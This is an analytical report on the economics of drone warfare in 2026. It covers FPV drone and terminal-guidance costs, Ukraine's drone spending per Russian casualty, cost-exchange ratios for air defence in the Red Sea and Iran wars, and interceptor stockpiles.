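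SkyFall alone makes 123,000 drones a month, and Ukraine is on course to build 6 to 7 million FPV drones in 2026, according to *Pentagon’un 1,1 milyar dolarlık dron hesabı tutmadı* (Oral, 2026). Larger orders alone may not bring prices down. In its revised target, the Pentagon assumes that the price falls by 40 per cent as orders grow fivefold, or about 20 per cent for each doubling, but the JDAM's price fell by only 6 per cent after inflation while annual orders grew 37-fold. American drone prices could fall further because the domestic parts industry is new and has more room to improve, but so far extra demand has mainly produced shortages.

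Designs also change quickly. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* describes a cycle of about 45 days, driven by battlefield feedback. The Pentagon testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee that winning companies would revise their drones weekly or monthly. A drone that will be out of date within months does not need to survive 20 years in a warehouse, and its maker can switch to a cheaper part without years of requalification, but unused stock loses its value just as quickly.

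Software costs almost nothing to copy. If a guidance program cost $5 million to write (an invented figure), it would add $500 per drone across 10,000 drones, more than the drone itself costs. Across 500,000 drones it would add $10 each, and most of the remaining cost of guidance would be the processor that runs the program. A country that builds millions of drones can therefore add guidance very cheaply.

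### What terminal guidance adds

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company founded in 2023, makes the best-documented guidance module, the TFL-1. It is a small onboard computer that takes over once the pilot has marked a target from several hundred metres away. According to DroneXL, the pilot of the newest drone to carry the module can mark a target from 1,000 metres, even a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour. If jamming cuts the link before the pilot has marked a target, a cruise mode keeps the drone on course until the link returns.

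Velhan, citing Le Monde, reports in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* that the module costs $50 to $100, less than 10 per cent of the price of a typical FPV drone. That percentage looks low, since $50 to $100 is 11 to 22 per cent of the price of the $448 Vyriy. The Fourth Law itself has given both 10 per cent and 10 to 20 per cent. It also says the module multiplies successful strikes by two to four.

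If an ordinary drone costs $400 and hits one time in five, each hit costs $2,000. Adding the module changes the cost per hit as follows.

| Effect on hits | Hit rate | Cost per hit if the module adds 10% | Cost per hit if it adds 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 40% | $1,100 (down 45%) | $1,200 (down 40%) |
| Quadrupled | 80% | $550 (down 73%) | $600 (down 70%) |

The module's price hardly matters, because even a module that adds 20 per cent to the cost of a drone pays for itself once the hit rate rises from 20 to 24 per cent. The crew's starting hit rate matters much more. A crew that already hits half the time can at most double its rate, so the module is worth most to inexperienced pilots and crews facing heavy jamming.

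These multipliers come from the manufacturer, and there is little independent evidence for them. The Fourth Law reports a hit rate of around 80 per cent in combat, which would imply that drones without the module hit 20 to 40 per cent of the time. In Velhan's report, one unit hit its targets with all of its first 10 launches, including targets in places the radio link could not reach. The other unit, the 412th Nemesis brigade, succeeded with about half of its first 20. With so few launches, the brigade's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent. Velhan doesn't give either crew's hit rate with ordinary drones, so we cannot calculate a multiplier from these results.

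Crews also have a reason to favour the module. Ukraine rewards confirmed strikes with points that units can spend on equipment, and The Fourth Law says that strikes with TFL-1 drones earn extra points. This could lead crews to save the module for easy targets or to report its successes more diligently than its failures. Still, even a slight rise in the hit rate would make the module worth buying, and it addresses a common cause of misses, the loss of the radio link. It very probably lowers the cost per hit, though perhaps by much less than 73 per cent.

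Rival developers are working on the same problem, but an engineer quoted in Velhan's report says reliable performance is "extremely difficult", especially when recognising soldiers on foot without advanced optics. The Pentagon's second-round document lists similar features as attributes of particular interest: "robust pixel locking", automated target recognition and control of several drones by one operator. It requires none of them and sets no higher price for them, so the $3,500 or $4,500 price of a drone has to cover any autonomy.

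### How autonomous are the drones in use?

Terminal guidance is common in Ukraine, but the share of drones that have it is hard to estimate. DroneXL reported in July 2026 that Ukrainian factories fit TFL modules to tens of thousands of drones every month. Oral's forecast of 6 to 7 million FPV drones a year is 500,000 to 580,000 a month. If "tens of thousands" means 20,000 to 90,000, between 3 and 18 per cent of new Ukrainian FPV drones carry a TFL module.

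The share with any terminal guidance must be higher, because other companies make modules too. DroneXL says last-mile targeting was already standard across the Ukrainian FPV fleet in October 2025. In September 2025, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, The Fourth Law's chief executive, predicted only that most front-line drones would have it within six to nine months. For most new drones to have it by mid-2026, the company's rivals would have to be supplying well over half of all modules. That is possible, but Azhnyuk's company sells the guidance, and his forecast is not enough evidence that most Ukrainian FPV drones are now guided.

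Weapons that choose their own targets are much rarer. A person still picks every target for a TFL-1 drone. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reported around the end of 2025 that fully autonomous drones were "not yet widely present" in the war. According to DroneXL, Ukraine also leaves the choice of target to people in its long-range strikes because those drones spend hours over areas where civilians live.

The most likely exception is the V2U, a Russian drone. Ukrainian military intelligence says it can search for and select targets itself, which would make it an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. But according to Velhan's report, it has only partly autonomous navigation and a range of about 100 kilometres, and Ukrainian experts believe it is entering mass production. Wreckage can reveal a powerful processor and perhaps the software, but it rarely shows whether a person chose the target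 on a particular flight.

The Fourth Law has published a plan to move from terminal guidance to autonomous bombing, where the operator still picks the target, and then to "autonomous search and destroy". The company expects software to carry out some standardised missions independently within five to ten years. SamSearch's *DoD Grants Shield AI Contract for LUCAS Drone Autonomous Software Integration* reports that the Pentagon has hired Shield AI to add swarming software to LUCAS, with a demonstration due in autumn 2026. Such software could coordinate a group of drones without choosing what they attack.

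Searching for targets may cost more than terminal guidance because it requires better sensors. The Fourth Law sells a module that helps pilots spot incoming Shaheds for about $300, or $800 with a thermal camera. If an FPV drone needed similar equipment to search for targets, adding $800 would triple the price of a $400 drone, and the hit rate would have to more than triple to justify it. The comparison is rough because detecting a hot engine against the sky differs from detecting a truck under trees. On a $35,000 drone, the same equipment would add about 2 per cent to the price. Full autonomy may therefore make financial sense first on larger drones, or where pilots are scarce.

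### Ukraine's cost per casualty

Ukraine's specialist drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, and its commander, Robert Brovdi, also publish figures for drone spending per Russian casualty. Khomenko's *Ukraine’s Drone Strategy Leaves Russia Losing More Troops Than It Can Replace* reports that on 4 May 2026 the branch put the cost at about $882 per confirmed strike on a soldier. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's drone chief reveals how much it costs to eliminate one Russian* (2026) reports that Brovdi told Reuters in June that the average over the past year was about $918. DroneXL (2026) had given $878 in March.

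TechLetters' *Scaling to autonomous war drones* compares these numbers with an estimate of about $1,650 for 2024, which would mean a fall of 44 to 47 per cent. It attributes the figures generally to Ukrainian commanders and officials but cites no document for 2024, so the size of the fall is less well supported than the present level, which has an official source. TechLetters also extends the trend to 2030, reaching $270 to $400 in what it calls an aggressive scenario, but the trend rests on too little data to treat this range as a forecast.

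The official figure seems to cover only what Brovdi calls "the plastic and metal of a drone". It apparently leaves out the crews' pay, training and ground equipment, as well as the people and scouting drones that find the targets. The figure is also not a cost per death, because Ukraine's count of drone casualties includes soldiers "killed or incapacitated", according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones killing Russian troops faster than Moscow can replace them*.

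The count relies on videos that drone crews submit. According to Fortune (2026), crews earn 12 points for each soldier they hit and can exchange the points for more drones. Video is better evidence than a verbal claim, but the reward encourages crews to count doubtful hits. The branch has 2.5 per cent of Ukraine's military personnel but claims to cause a third of Russian losses, so other units probably spend more per casualty.

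The figure is also surprisingly low, because it would pay for only about two guided FPV drones. If crews used only FPVs, about half of the drones would have to hit a soldier, but The Fourth Law's claims imply a hit rate of 20 to 40 per cent without its module. Reusable bomber drones and strikes that hit several soldiers at once could explain the difference, but so could an incomplete count of the drones that missed. The calculation also depends on how the branch divides its costs between types of target, because soldiers made up only 90,470 of the 305,700 targets it struck in 11 months.

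Even if the fall in cost per casualty since 2024 is real, terminal guidance probably explains only part of it. With a TFL-1 on 18 per cent of drones, the top of the range above, the average cost per hit across all drones would be about 14 per cent lower if the module doubles hits and 34 per cent lower if it quadruples them. Rival modules would lower it further. But the cost per casualty also falls when pilots gain experience, when crews switch to fibre-optic drones, which cannot be jammed, or when Russia sends more infantry into the open.

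## What does the cost-exchange ratio tell a defender?

The cost-exchange ratio divides what a defender spends to stop a weapon by what that weapon cost the attacker. When the ratio is far above 1, the attacker can force the defender to spend much more than the attacker does, which matters in a long war. But the ratio is a poor guide to whether a particular interceptor is worth firing, since that depends on what the incoming weapon would otherwise destroy. Defenders also can't use it to predict when they will run out of interceptors.

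In the example below, a defender fires Patriots, American missiles that can stop aircraft and ballistic missiles, at Shahed-type drones. The prices, $4 million per Patriot and $35,000 per drone, come from Horowitz and Kahn. The other values are assumptions. The defender owns 1,000 missiles, faces 1,000 drones a day and fires one missile at each drone. Of the missiles fired, 90 per cent destroy their target, and a drone that gets through would destroy a $100 million radar.

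| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How do the two prices compare? | $4 million ÷ $35,000 | 114 to 1 |
| How does the cost of destroying a drone compare with its price? | ($4 million ÷ 0.9) ÷ $35,000 | 127 to 1 |
| What does the attacker pay for each drone that gets through? | $35,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9) | $350,000 |
| Is a missile worth firing to save the radar? | $4 million against 0.9 × $100 million | Yes, it prevents $90 million of expected damage |
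| How long will the missiles last? | 1,000 missiles ÷ 1,000 drones a day | One day, in which they destroy about 900 drones |

### A measure from the Cold War

In the 1960s American analysts concluded that the Soviet Union could add nuclear warheads much more cheaply than the United States could expand its defences against them. That conclusion helped persuade Washington to accept severe limits on missile defence. The comparison became important again in the 1980s with the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. In *Cost of space-based laser ballistic missile defense*, Field and Spergel defined the cost-exchange ratio as the defence's cost of destroying one missile divided by the attacker's cost of deploying one more.

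In 1985 Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, proposed that any missile defence should be "cost effective at the margin". According to a press report from the period (Reagan Library, 2025), this meant that overwhelming the defence had to cost the Soviet Union more than maintaining it cost the United States. In *A Curious Criterion*, Costlow (2022) objects that officials seem to apply this test only to missile defence, and would instead judge cost against a system's purpose and the value the country places on it.

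Nitze was considering systems that nobody had built, so all their costs could still be avoided. A warship's captain has missiles that the navy has already bought, so the relevant cost is that of replacing them, which can be higher. *Over 11,000 munitions in 16 Days of the Iran War*, a guest commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that the US Navy needed over $2 billion to replace $1 billion of munitions. If Patriots followed the same pattern, the ratio of 127 would double.

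### From price tags to cost per kill

Public complaints usually use the simplest version of the ratio. Bill LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said that shooting down a $50,000 drone with a $3 million missile was "not a good cost equation", according to Axios' *The Pentagon's growing costly headache* (2024). The ratio in that example is 60 to 1, but it is very different for other interceptors.

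| Interceptor | Price | Ratio against a $35,000 drone if it never misses | Kill probability needed for a ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | $4 million | 114 | Impossible |
| Coyote, a small American interceptor | $125,000 | 3.6 | Impossible |
| APKWS, a guided rocket | $35,000 | 1 | 100% |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,000 | 0.06 | 6% |

Horowitz and Kahn give the first two prices. The rocket price is an upper limit from an opinion article in The Washington Times (2026), and the interceptor drone price is the top of a range in Fortune (2026). Even if only one interceptor drone in ten hit its target, the ten together would cost less than the Shahed they destroyed.

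A defender using interceptors with price *c* and kill probability *p* spends *c*/*p* on average for each drone destroyed. Defenders often spend more because they fire two at once, in case the first misses and leaves no time for another shot. If two Patriots each have a 90 per cent chance of a kill and their failures are independent, the pair has a 99 per cent chance, but the cost-exchange ratio rises to about 231. A defender with time to check the first result before firing again gets the same 99 per cent chance with an average of 1.1 missiles instead of two.

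Good radar coverage can improve the cost-exchange ratio as much as a large price cut. FPRI's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* (2025) similarly criticizes industry for concentrating on interceptors priced like the drones they destroy and neglecting data sharing between services and countries. Losing radars can make the ratio much worse. In its discussion of damaged radars in the Iran war, RUSI mentions eight Patriots used against one drone, which would be a ratio of over 900.

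The ratio for a whole defence is also hard to calculate. CSIS did not calculate it for Ukraine because its data were not detailed enough, and Ukraine stops some Shaheds cheaply with machine guns or false navigation signals. A few expensive shots can greatly raise the average cost. Suppose a defender destroys most drones with $2,000 interceptor drones that succeed half the time, so each kill costs $4,000 on average, and destroys the rest with Patriots. The overall ratio falls below 1 only if Patriots account for fewer than about one in 140 kills.

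A defender that is much richer than its attacker may be able to afford even an unfavourable ratio. An attacker that launched 404 Shaheds every day for a year would spend about $5.2 billion on them. With a 90 per cent kill probability, destroying them all would cost about $20 billion with Coyotes and $655 billion with Patriots. The United States could pay the $20 billion, but Ukraine would struggle to.

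### What each success costs the attacker

The attacker's cost for each drone that gets through is the drone's price divided by the share the defender fails to stop. When the interception rate is already high, a small improvement raises this cost sharply. If the defender in the example stopped 99 per cent of drones instead of 90 per cent, each drone that got through would cost the attacker $3.5 million instead of $350,000, but the cost-exchange ratio would improve only from 127 to 115.

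The same arithmetic can favour the attacker. CSIS's *Russia’s Massed Strikes* reports that the share of Shaheds penetrating Ukraine's defences rose from under 10 per cent to nearly 20 per cent, which would roughly halve Russia's cost for each drone that gets through.

An attacker can choose between weapons by comparing their cost per target struck. CSIS estimates that Russia pays around $1 million per target struck with the Kh-22, possibly its most cost-effective missile. On these figures, Ukraine would have to stop about 96.5 per cent of Shahed drones before they cost Russia more per target than the missile. But the Kh-22 carries about 20 times as much explosive, so the drone's advantage applies only to targets that a small warhead can damage. The drone's estimated cost per target may be too high, because the data include cheap decoys counted as Shaheds.

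### Whether a shot is worth firing

A defender deciding whether to fire needs to know how much damage the interceptor is likely to prevent. If an unintercepted drone has a probability *h* of hitting, and a hit would cost the defender *L*, firing is worthwhile when *c* is less than *p* × *h* × *L*. The drone's price does not appear in this formula. A Patriot is worth firing to save the $100 million radar even if the drone has only a 5 per cent chance of hitting it, but not to save a $4 million building, however much the drone cost.

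The purchase price of a target can understate *L*. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that the United States has received only 13 radars for THAAD, its system for stopping ballistic missiles at high altitude, so it could not easily replace one. Loss of life is even harder to value in dollars. In The Washington Times, Robert Greenway, a former Trump administration official, cites Tower 22 in Jordan, where a single drone killed three American soldiers in January 2024.

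Passing this test shows only that firing is better than doing nothing. Suppose the defender could instead fire a $125,000 Coyote with an assumed kill probability of 0.7. If there is time for only one shot and the drone is certain to hit unless intercepted, the Coyote is the better choice for targets worth less than about $19 million. Above that, the Patriot's higher kill probability is worth the extra cost. If there is time for two shots, the defender should fire the Coyote first and use the Patriot only after a miss. For the radar, this raises the chance of a kill to 97 per cent and cuts the average cost to about $1.3 million.

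### The dispute over the Red Sea

Yemen's Houthis began attacking merchant ships in late 2023, and American warships shot down their drones with missiles costing millions of dollars. TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired In Ongoing Red Sea* reports that the Navy's surface fleet fired 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 SM-6s, 20 other missiles and 160 shells in 15 months. Schuh (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of a Missile*, prices the SM-2 at $2.2 million and the SM-6 at $4.3 million, so the SM-2s and SM-6s alone cost about $608 million.

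Dawn, citing Politico, reported an American estimate of $2,000 for each Houthi drone, which would make a $2 million missile 1,000 times as expensive as its target. *Calculating The True Value of Air Defence* (Shiffer, 2024), written for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, puts Houthi drones and missiles at $30,000 to $1 million and the ratios between 2 and 100. The Houthis used many kinds of weapon, so both estimates may be right for some of them, but a single ratio for the whole campaign would mean little.

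Wes Rumbaugh, a missile defence researcher, argues in CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* that cost-exchange comparisons ignore the choices available to a ship's crew. Protecting merchant ships across a wide area takes long-range missiles, which cost more. A warship can fire only what it loaded in port, and captains expecting ballistic missiles had to carry interceptors that could stop them. Cheaper weapons can also bring more risk. The USS Gravely, a $2 billion destroyer, once shot down a cruise missile with gun rounds that probably cost less than the missile, but the missile came within a mile of the ship.

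Rumbaugh also notes that American defensive missiles cost only about twice as much as American offensive ones. This explains why interceptors are expensive, but it has little bearing on the Red Sea, where the targets included much cheaper drones. The stronger argument is that the Navy was protecting a route that carried about 10 per cent of global seaborne trade in 2023.

Shiffer tries to quantify that benefit. On 9 January 2024, American and British forces spent roughly $17 million stopping 24 drones and missiles. Later that month the Houthis hit the tanker Marlin Luanda, which together with its cargo was worth about $120 million, or seven times as much. Shiffer also compares the $17 million with the estimated $10 billion a day that closing the Red Sea and Suez route would cost, and arrives at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 588 to 1.

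These figures overstate the benefit. The Marlin Luanda caught fire but did not sink, so a hit does not always mean a total loss. The $10 billion, from a BBC report, is the value of goods held up each day by the 2021 Suez Canal blockage, and most delayed cargo still arrives. Shiffer reports that more than 55 per cent of shipping diverted around Africa despite the naval defence, so the missiles did not prevent much of the disruption. Still, individual shots could easily be worthwhile. If a drone had a 10 per cent chance of destroying a ship and cargo worth $120 million, an SM-6 with a kill probability of 0.9 would prevent $10.8 million of expected damage at a cost of $4.3 million.

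Peter Mitchell, an American air defence officer writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, worries that complaints about firing expensive interceptors at cheap drones will lead the Pentagon to buy too few of the interceptors that can stop ballistic missiles. Mitchell compares a $4 million Patriot with a $2.5 billion destroyer, and credits air defence with deterring some attacks altogether. This deterrent effect is plausible but very hard to measure. Mitchell agrees, however, that firing Patriots at $500 drones is unsustainable.

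The cost-exchange ratio is more useful to planners than to captains, and there is less disagreement about this than the argument over the ratio suggests. Planners have months to decide which weapons a ship carries. Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, the Navy's director of surface warfare, said the Navy should "absolutely" find cheaper ways to shoot down drones, according to Janes. Task & Purpose's *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles* reports that by mid-2024 the Navy had begun using cheaper Sidewinder and Hellfire missiles against Houthi drones. Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, the head of the Navy's surface forces, said that captains are not worried about what a missile costs, "nor should they be". A captain under attack has to protect the ship with whatever is aboard.

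Planners also have to decide which costs to count. Schuh argues that the missile's price leaves out the destroyer, its crew, fuel and logistics, which can cost far more. Those costs are the same whichever missile the ship fires, but they matter when planners are choosing between sending a destroyer and defending the area some other way.

### When missiles run out

Firing a missile can be worth its price and still be a mistake if the defender will need the missile more later. Suppose the defender has one Patriot left, and there is a 30 per cent chance that a ballistic missile will threaten a $500 million target before more Patriots arrive. With a kill probability of 0.9, saving the Patriot for that threat prevents an expected $135 million of damage. Firing it now to protect the radar prevents $90 million. The defender should hold fire, even though the shot would prevent damage worth more than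 20 times the missile's price.

*The Fighter Problem* (Bartroff and Samuel-Cahn, 2011) models this choice mathematically. A fighter aircraft with a fixed number of missiles meets enemy planes at random times. Firing more missiles at one plane raises the chance of destroying it but leaves fewer for the next. The best number to fire depends on how many missiles remain and how much flying time is left. The missiles have no price in this model, so the only reason to save one is to use it against a later plane.

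According to Mitchell, Israel conserved interceptors in October 2024 by letting through some Iranian ballistic missiles that it judged less destructive. The analyst Kelly Grieco says in Army Times' *Race of attrition* (2026) that American forces would have to do the same before their stocks ran out.

A defence is sustainable only if its stock and production outlast the attacker's. The Red Sea campaign came close to meeting this condition for the SM-6. CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory* reports that the Navy's 2017–2023 contract was for 125 of the missiles a year. The Navy fired 80 in 15 months, about half of what it would have bought in that time at that rate. But it was also using up missiles it might need in a war with China.

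Patriots fail the test badly if a defender uses them against every drone. Park reports in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that American Patriot stocks had fallen below 1,000 by July 2026. A deal is intended to triple annual production to 2,000, or between five and six a day (Defense One, 2026). Ukraine's top commander, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in January that Russia was making 404 Shahed-type drones a day and planned to reach 1,000 (Reuters, *Ukraine's top commander says Russia plans big boost in drone production*).

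Stopping 1,000 drones a day with Patriots alone would take more than 400,000 missiles a year and cost about $1.6 trillion. No country could build that many, even if it had the money. If cheaper weapons stopped 99 per cent of the drones, leaving ten a day for the Patriots, a stock of 1,000 missiles replenished at 2,000 a year would last nearly six months. But that would leave no Patriots for ballistic missiles, and Park sees no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD for stopping those.

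A defender with a favourable cost-exchange ratio can still run short of interceptors. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* finds that Ukraine kept a favourable ratio against Russian drones while depleting its expensive Western interceptors. Shooting down some drones cheaply can lower the average cost per kill, but it does not replace the scarce missiles that only Western factories make.

Rumbaugh defended the spending in the Red Sea but wrote that air defences there "buy time" to end the threat by other means. After the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, Rumbaugh judged American interceptor stocks and production insufficient. The two positions are consistent, because each shot can be worthwhile even if forces fire more interceptors than factories can replace. The RUSI commentary argues that governments should ask whether a force can still fire on day 20 and day 60 of a war.

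Shortages may already have constrained American policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* says that a lack of interceptors reportedly persuaded President Trump to call off a major attack on Iran in July 2026. Trump and the Pentagon deny any shortage, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump hits pause on Iran war, amid reports of depleted US munitions* (2026). Their denial is hard to reconcile with Park's estimate of the Patriot stock, and governments at war have good reason to deny shortages.

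Over several years, a defender can pay for new factories, so price matters more and existing stocks matter less. The defender still cannot buy missiles immediately, and rushed or irregular orders can be expensive. The price of one version of the SM-3, a naval interceptor for ballistic missiles, rose from around $9 million in the 2021 budget to nearly $24 million in the 2024 supplemental funding, which Rumbaugh attributes to uncertainty about future orders.

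### How autonomy could change the calculation

People chose the drones' targets in nearly all of these cases, so applying the results to autonomous weapons takes some guesswork. Autonomy would probably have only a small direct effect on the ratio. Adding $800 of sensors to a $35,000 drone would reduce the ratio in the example from 127 to 124.

Resistance to jamming could matter much more. Suppose jamming diverts half of an attacker's drones and interceptors destroy 80 per cent of the rest, so that 10 per cent get through. If the drones could navigate by camera, jamming would not divert them and the interceptors would face twice as many. Even if the interceptors still destroyed 80 per cent, twice as many drones would get through and the defender's stock of interceptors would last half as long. The attacker's cost per success would fall from $350,000 to about $179,000, including the extra sensors.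 The drones would need only autonomous navigation, so people could still choose every target.

A drone that chose its own targets could also threaten mobile radars and missile launchers, which a basic Shahed cannot find once they move. The defender would then have reason to fire Patriot missiles at more of the incoming drones, and would use up its missiles faster. If cheap decoys could fool the drones' software, fewer of the drones would be worth shooting down with a Patriot.

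## Can defences keep up with cheap drones?

Defences stopped most of the cheap drones launched in 2026, but often with weapons too scarce or expensive to use indefinitely. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February, the defenders intercepted up to nine in ten Iranian drones and missiles, but by late July the United States had only about a third of its Patriot missiles left. In Ukraine, interceptor drones costing around $2,000 became so effective against Russia's ordinary Geran drones that Russia switched to faster, jet-powered ones. Nearly half of those got through in September, but by December Ukraine was stopping about 80 per cent of them. People chose the targets of nearly all the attacking drones in both wars, so these results are only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons.

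### What got through in the Iran war

Iran launched 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones in roughly the first 100 hours, according to American figures in CSIS's *$3.7 Billion*. The pace then fell sharply, to an average of 33 missiles and 94 drones a day from the fifth day to about the sixteenth, according to the guest commentary that RUSI published. Jalal's *83% of Iran-Linked Attacks Struck Arab States* puts the total at 7,911 or more by 7 April, the day before a ceasefire took hold. Nearly three-quarters of those that Jalal sorts by type were drones. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) faced 35 per cent of the total, about twice Israel's share, and Long War Journal's *Iran's war against regional states* gives almost the same number for the UAE.

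The UAE's defence ministry published unusually detailed figures for the first few days, which Reuters (2026) compiled on 3 March.

| | Detected | Intercepted | Fell into the sea | Fell on UAE territory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | 186 | 172 (92%) | 13 | 1 |
| Drones | 812 | 755 (93%) | Not listed | 57 |

The two interception rates are almost identical, but 57 of the 58 weapons that came down in the country were drones. Qatar, by contrast, reported stopping 98 of 101 ballistic missiles but only 24 of 39 drones, which would fit a country that had prepared mainly for missiles.

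CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* puts the interception rates reported by some Gulf states at 80 to 90 per cent, about the same as Ukraine's best. That similarity makes the rates believable, but they may be a little high. The governments reporting them have an interest in looking well defended, and CSIS thought the Gulf states' early totals probably overstated the number of kills.

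The remaining tenth did a lot of damage. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* estimates that repairing American bases will cost $4.0 billion to $9.4 billion. Satellite images showed no stray craters, and most of the buildings Iran hit were unusable afterwards. The war killed 13 Americans, around 40 people in Israel and at least 30 in the Gulf states. Six of the Americans died on 1 March in a drone attack on a site at Shuaiba in Kuwait that reportedly lacked enough counter-drone and warning equipment, according to RUSI's *A Decade-Long Struggle to Thwart Iran's Drones Carries Warnings for the UK*.

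Analysts disagree about how much this damage affected the fighting. CSIS found little evidence that the attacks materially restricted American operations. Bruegel's *The costs and failures of air defence in the Iran conflict* (2026) reports that American forces had to pull back from some of their 13 bases in the region and fly from more distant ones. Both findings could be true, since aircraft can keep bombing from distant bases at greater expense. The Gulf states had more to lose than the United States. Nearly 70 per cent of the drones and missiles that Saudi Arabia reported intercepting in the first three weeks were heading for its oil-rich Eastern Province or particular oil facilities.

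Interception rates also leave out the damage done by falling wreckage. Long War Journal's *Despite ceasefire, Iran and its militias continue attacking regional states* (2026) describes how debris from successful interceptions damaged energy sites, ports and telecommunications facilities in early April. A drone destroyed above a refinery counts as a successful interception even if the refinery catches fire. A few days earlier, Long War Journal's *Iran and proxies fire fewer total projectiles* (2026) had found that attacks were causing more disruption and casualties even though Iran was launching fewer projectiles.

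### Ballistic missiles took most of the money

CSIS estimated that American forces spent about $1.7 billion on interceptors in the first 100 hours, with a range of $1.2 billion to $3.7 billion. The Pentagon had released few details of what it fired, so the analysts extrapolated from earlier campaigns. They soon replaced their estimate of the whole operation's cost, $3.7 billion after 100 hours, with one of $11.3 billion after six days. By the time of a ceasefire agreement in June, they put the American cost of the war at about $40 billion. That included $26.1 billion for munitions, which covers both interceptors and everything the United States fired at Iran.

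The RUSI commentary gives a much larger figure for defence alone. It uses a munitions ledger kept by the Payne Institute to estimate that the whole coalition spent at least $19 billion on missile interceptors in the first 16 days. Over the same period, the coalition fired about 509,500 rounds from C-RAM (automatic guns that protect bases against rockets, shells and drones) and similar weapons, which cost only about $25 million.

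The $19 billion figure is hard to check. Iran launched roughly 900 ballistic missiles in those 16 days, so the coalition would have spent about $21 million per Iranian missile, the price of five Patriot interceptors. That is possible if crews often fired several interceptors at one target or used more expensive types, but it is a high average.

Guns cannot stop ballistic missiles, which travel at 4,000 to 15,000 miles an hour. Only a few specialised systems, such as Patriot, THAAD and Israel's Arrow, can intercept them. A Shahed drone flies at about 120 miles an hour without manoeuvring, and many weapons can bring it down. Buying more guns could therefore have saved only the part of the $19 billion spent on stopping drones.

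Drones probably accounted for a small part of the spending on interceptors. Suppose defenders fired two $4 million Patriots at each of the first 500 ballistic missiles and one $125,000 Coyote at each of the first 2,000 drones. The drones would make up 80 per cent of the targets but 6 per cent of the $4.25 billion bill. If defenders fired a Patriot instead of a Coyote at one drone in 20, the drones' share of the bill would rise to 14 per cent.

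Bruegel says that the Gulf states used hundreds of Patriots against Shaheds, but CSIS says that the Gulf states and the United States generally did not fire Patriots at drones. CSIS is more likely to be right. Four Gulf states reported intercepting some 500 ballistic and cruise missiles by 3 March, which would have taken about 1,000 Patriots at two per missile. CSIS also reports that the Gulf states used helicopters, fixed-wing aircraft and short-range ground defences against drones. But crews under attack did fire some Patriots at drones.

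By the end of July the United States had 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors left, according to CSIS estimates reported by Stars and Stripes (2026). It also had 234 to 278 THAAD interceptors, down from 452 before the war. Even specialists are unsure of these stocks. In April, Responsible Statecraft reported a CSIS estimate that the United States had used more than 53 per cent of a starting stock of about 360 THAAD interceptors. On the July figures, the share used was lower, at 38 to 48 per cent, because CSIS had raised its estimate of the starting stock to 452.

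Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that replacing the interceptors will take "months and years", and CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* supports that assessment. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the Pentagon has meanwhile moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East. In November, while President Trump considered resuming the war, *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026) described a few American stocks as critically short.

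The defence might well have failed if Iran had kept up its opening pace of about 125 ballistic missiles a day. At two interceptors per missile, the coalition would have needed 250 a day, enough to empty the prewar American Patriot stock in about ten days. Instead, drone launches fell by about 80 per cent and missile launches by slightly less. Israel's armed forces said they had disabled 70 per cent of Iran's missile launchers by the sixteenth day. CSIS adds that Iran may also have been saving weapons, and that strikes on its leaders may have disrupted its chain of command. The coalition could keep up partly because it controlled much of the sky over Iran, an advantage few defenders can count on.

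### Ukraine makes interception cheap

Ukraine had too few expensive missiles to defend itself as the Gulf states did. When Russia began sending Gerans in 2022, Ukraine built a network of listening posts, which at first used mobile phones as microphones, and sent out gun crews, some with antique Maxim machine guns. Pilots hunted drones in aircraft ranging from 1970s propeller trainers to F-16s. Interception rates varied between 80 and 90 per cent, according to RUSI's history of these efforts. Russian salvos were so large that the drones that got through could still deliver hundreds or thousands of kilograms of explosive.

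Interceptor drones then made much of this defence cheap. According to Meduza (2026), radars, microphones and cameras detect an incoming Geran and track its course, and an operator launches a small electric quadcopter towards it. In the last stage of flight, an onboard computer recognises the Geran in the camera image and steers the interceptor into it. This terminal guidance makes hits much more likely and requires less skill from operators.

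By May 2026, Ukrainian interceptor drones had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types, according to Ukrainian sources cited in *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). Russia launched 2,500 drones from 11 to 17 May alone. If Ukraine stopped 85 per cent of them, it stopped over 2,100 that week. At that rate, Ukraine's defences as a whole would stop 3,500 drones in less than two weeks, so guns, jamming, aircraft and missiles must still have been stopping many of them.

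Russian launches then declined noticeably, and Harasym and colleagues conclude that Ukraine had gained the advantage. Launches may also have declined because Russia was already shifting to a new model.

### Russia pays for speed

Russia received its first jet-powered Geran, the Geran-3, in early 2025. It was essentially a Geran-2 with a small Chinese turbojet in place of the piston engine. It flew at 300 to 350 kilometres an hour, about twice as fast as the Geran-2, but had a shorter range and a smaller warhead. According to Meduza, Russia later fielded newer jet models in large numbers because the old Gerans had become ineffective. Estimates put the cost of building the newer models at several times that of the old ones.

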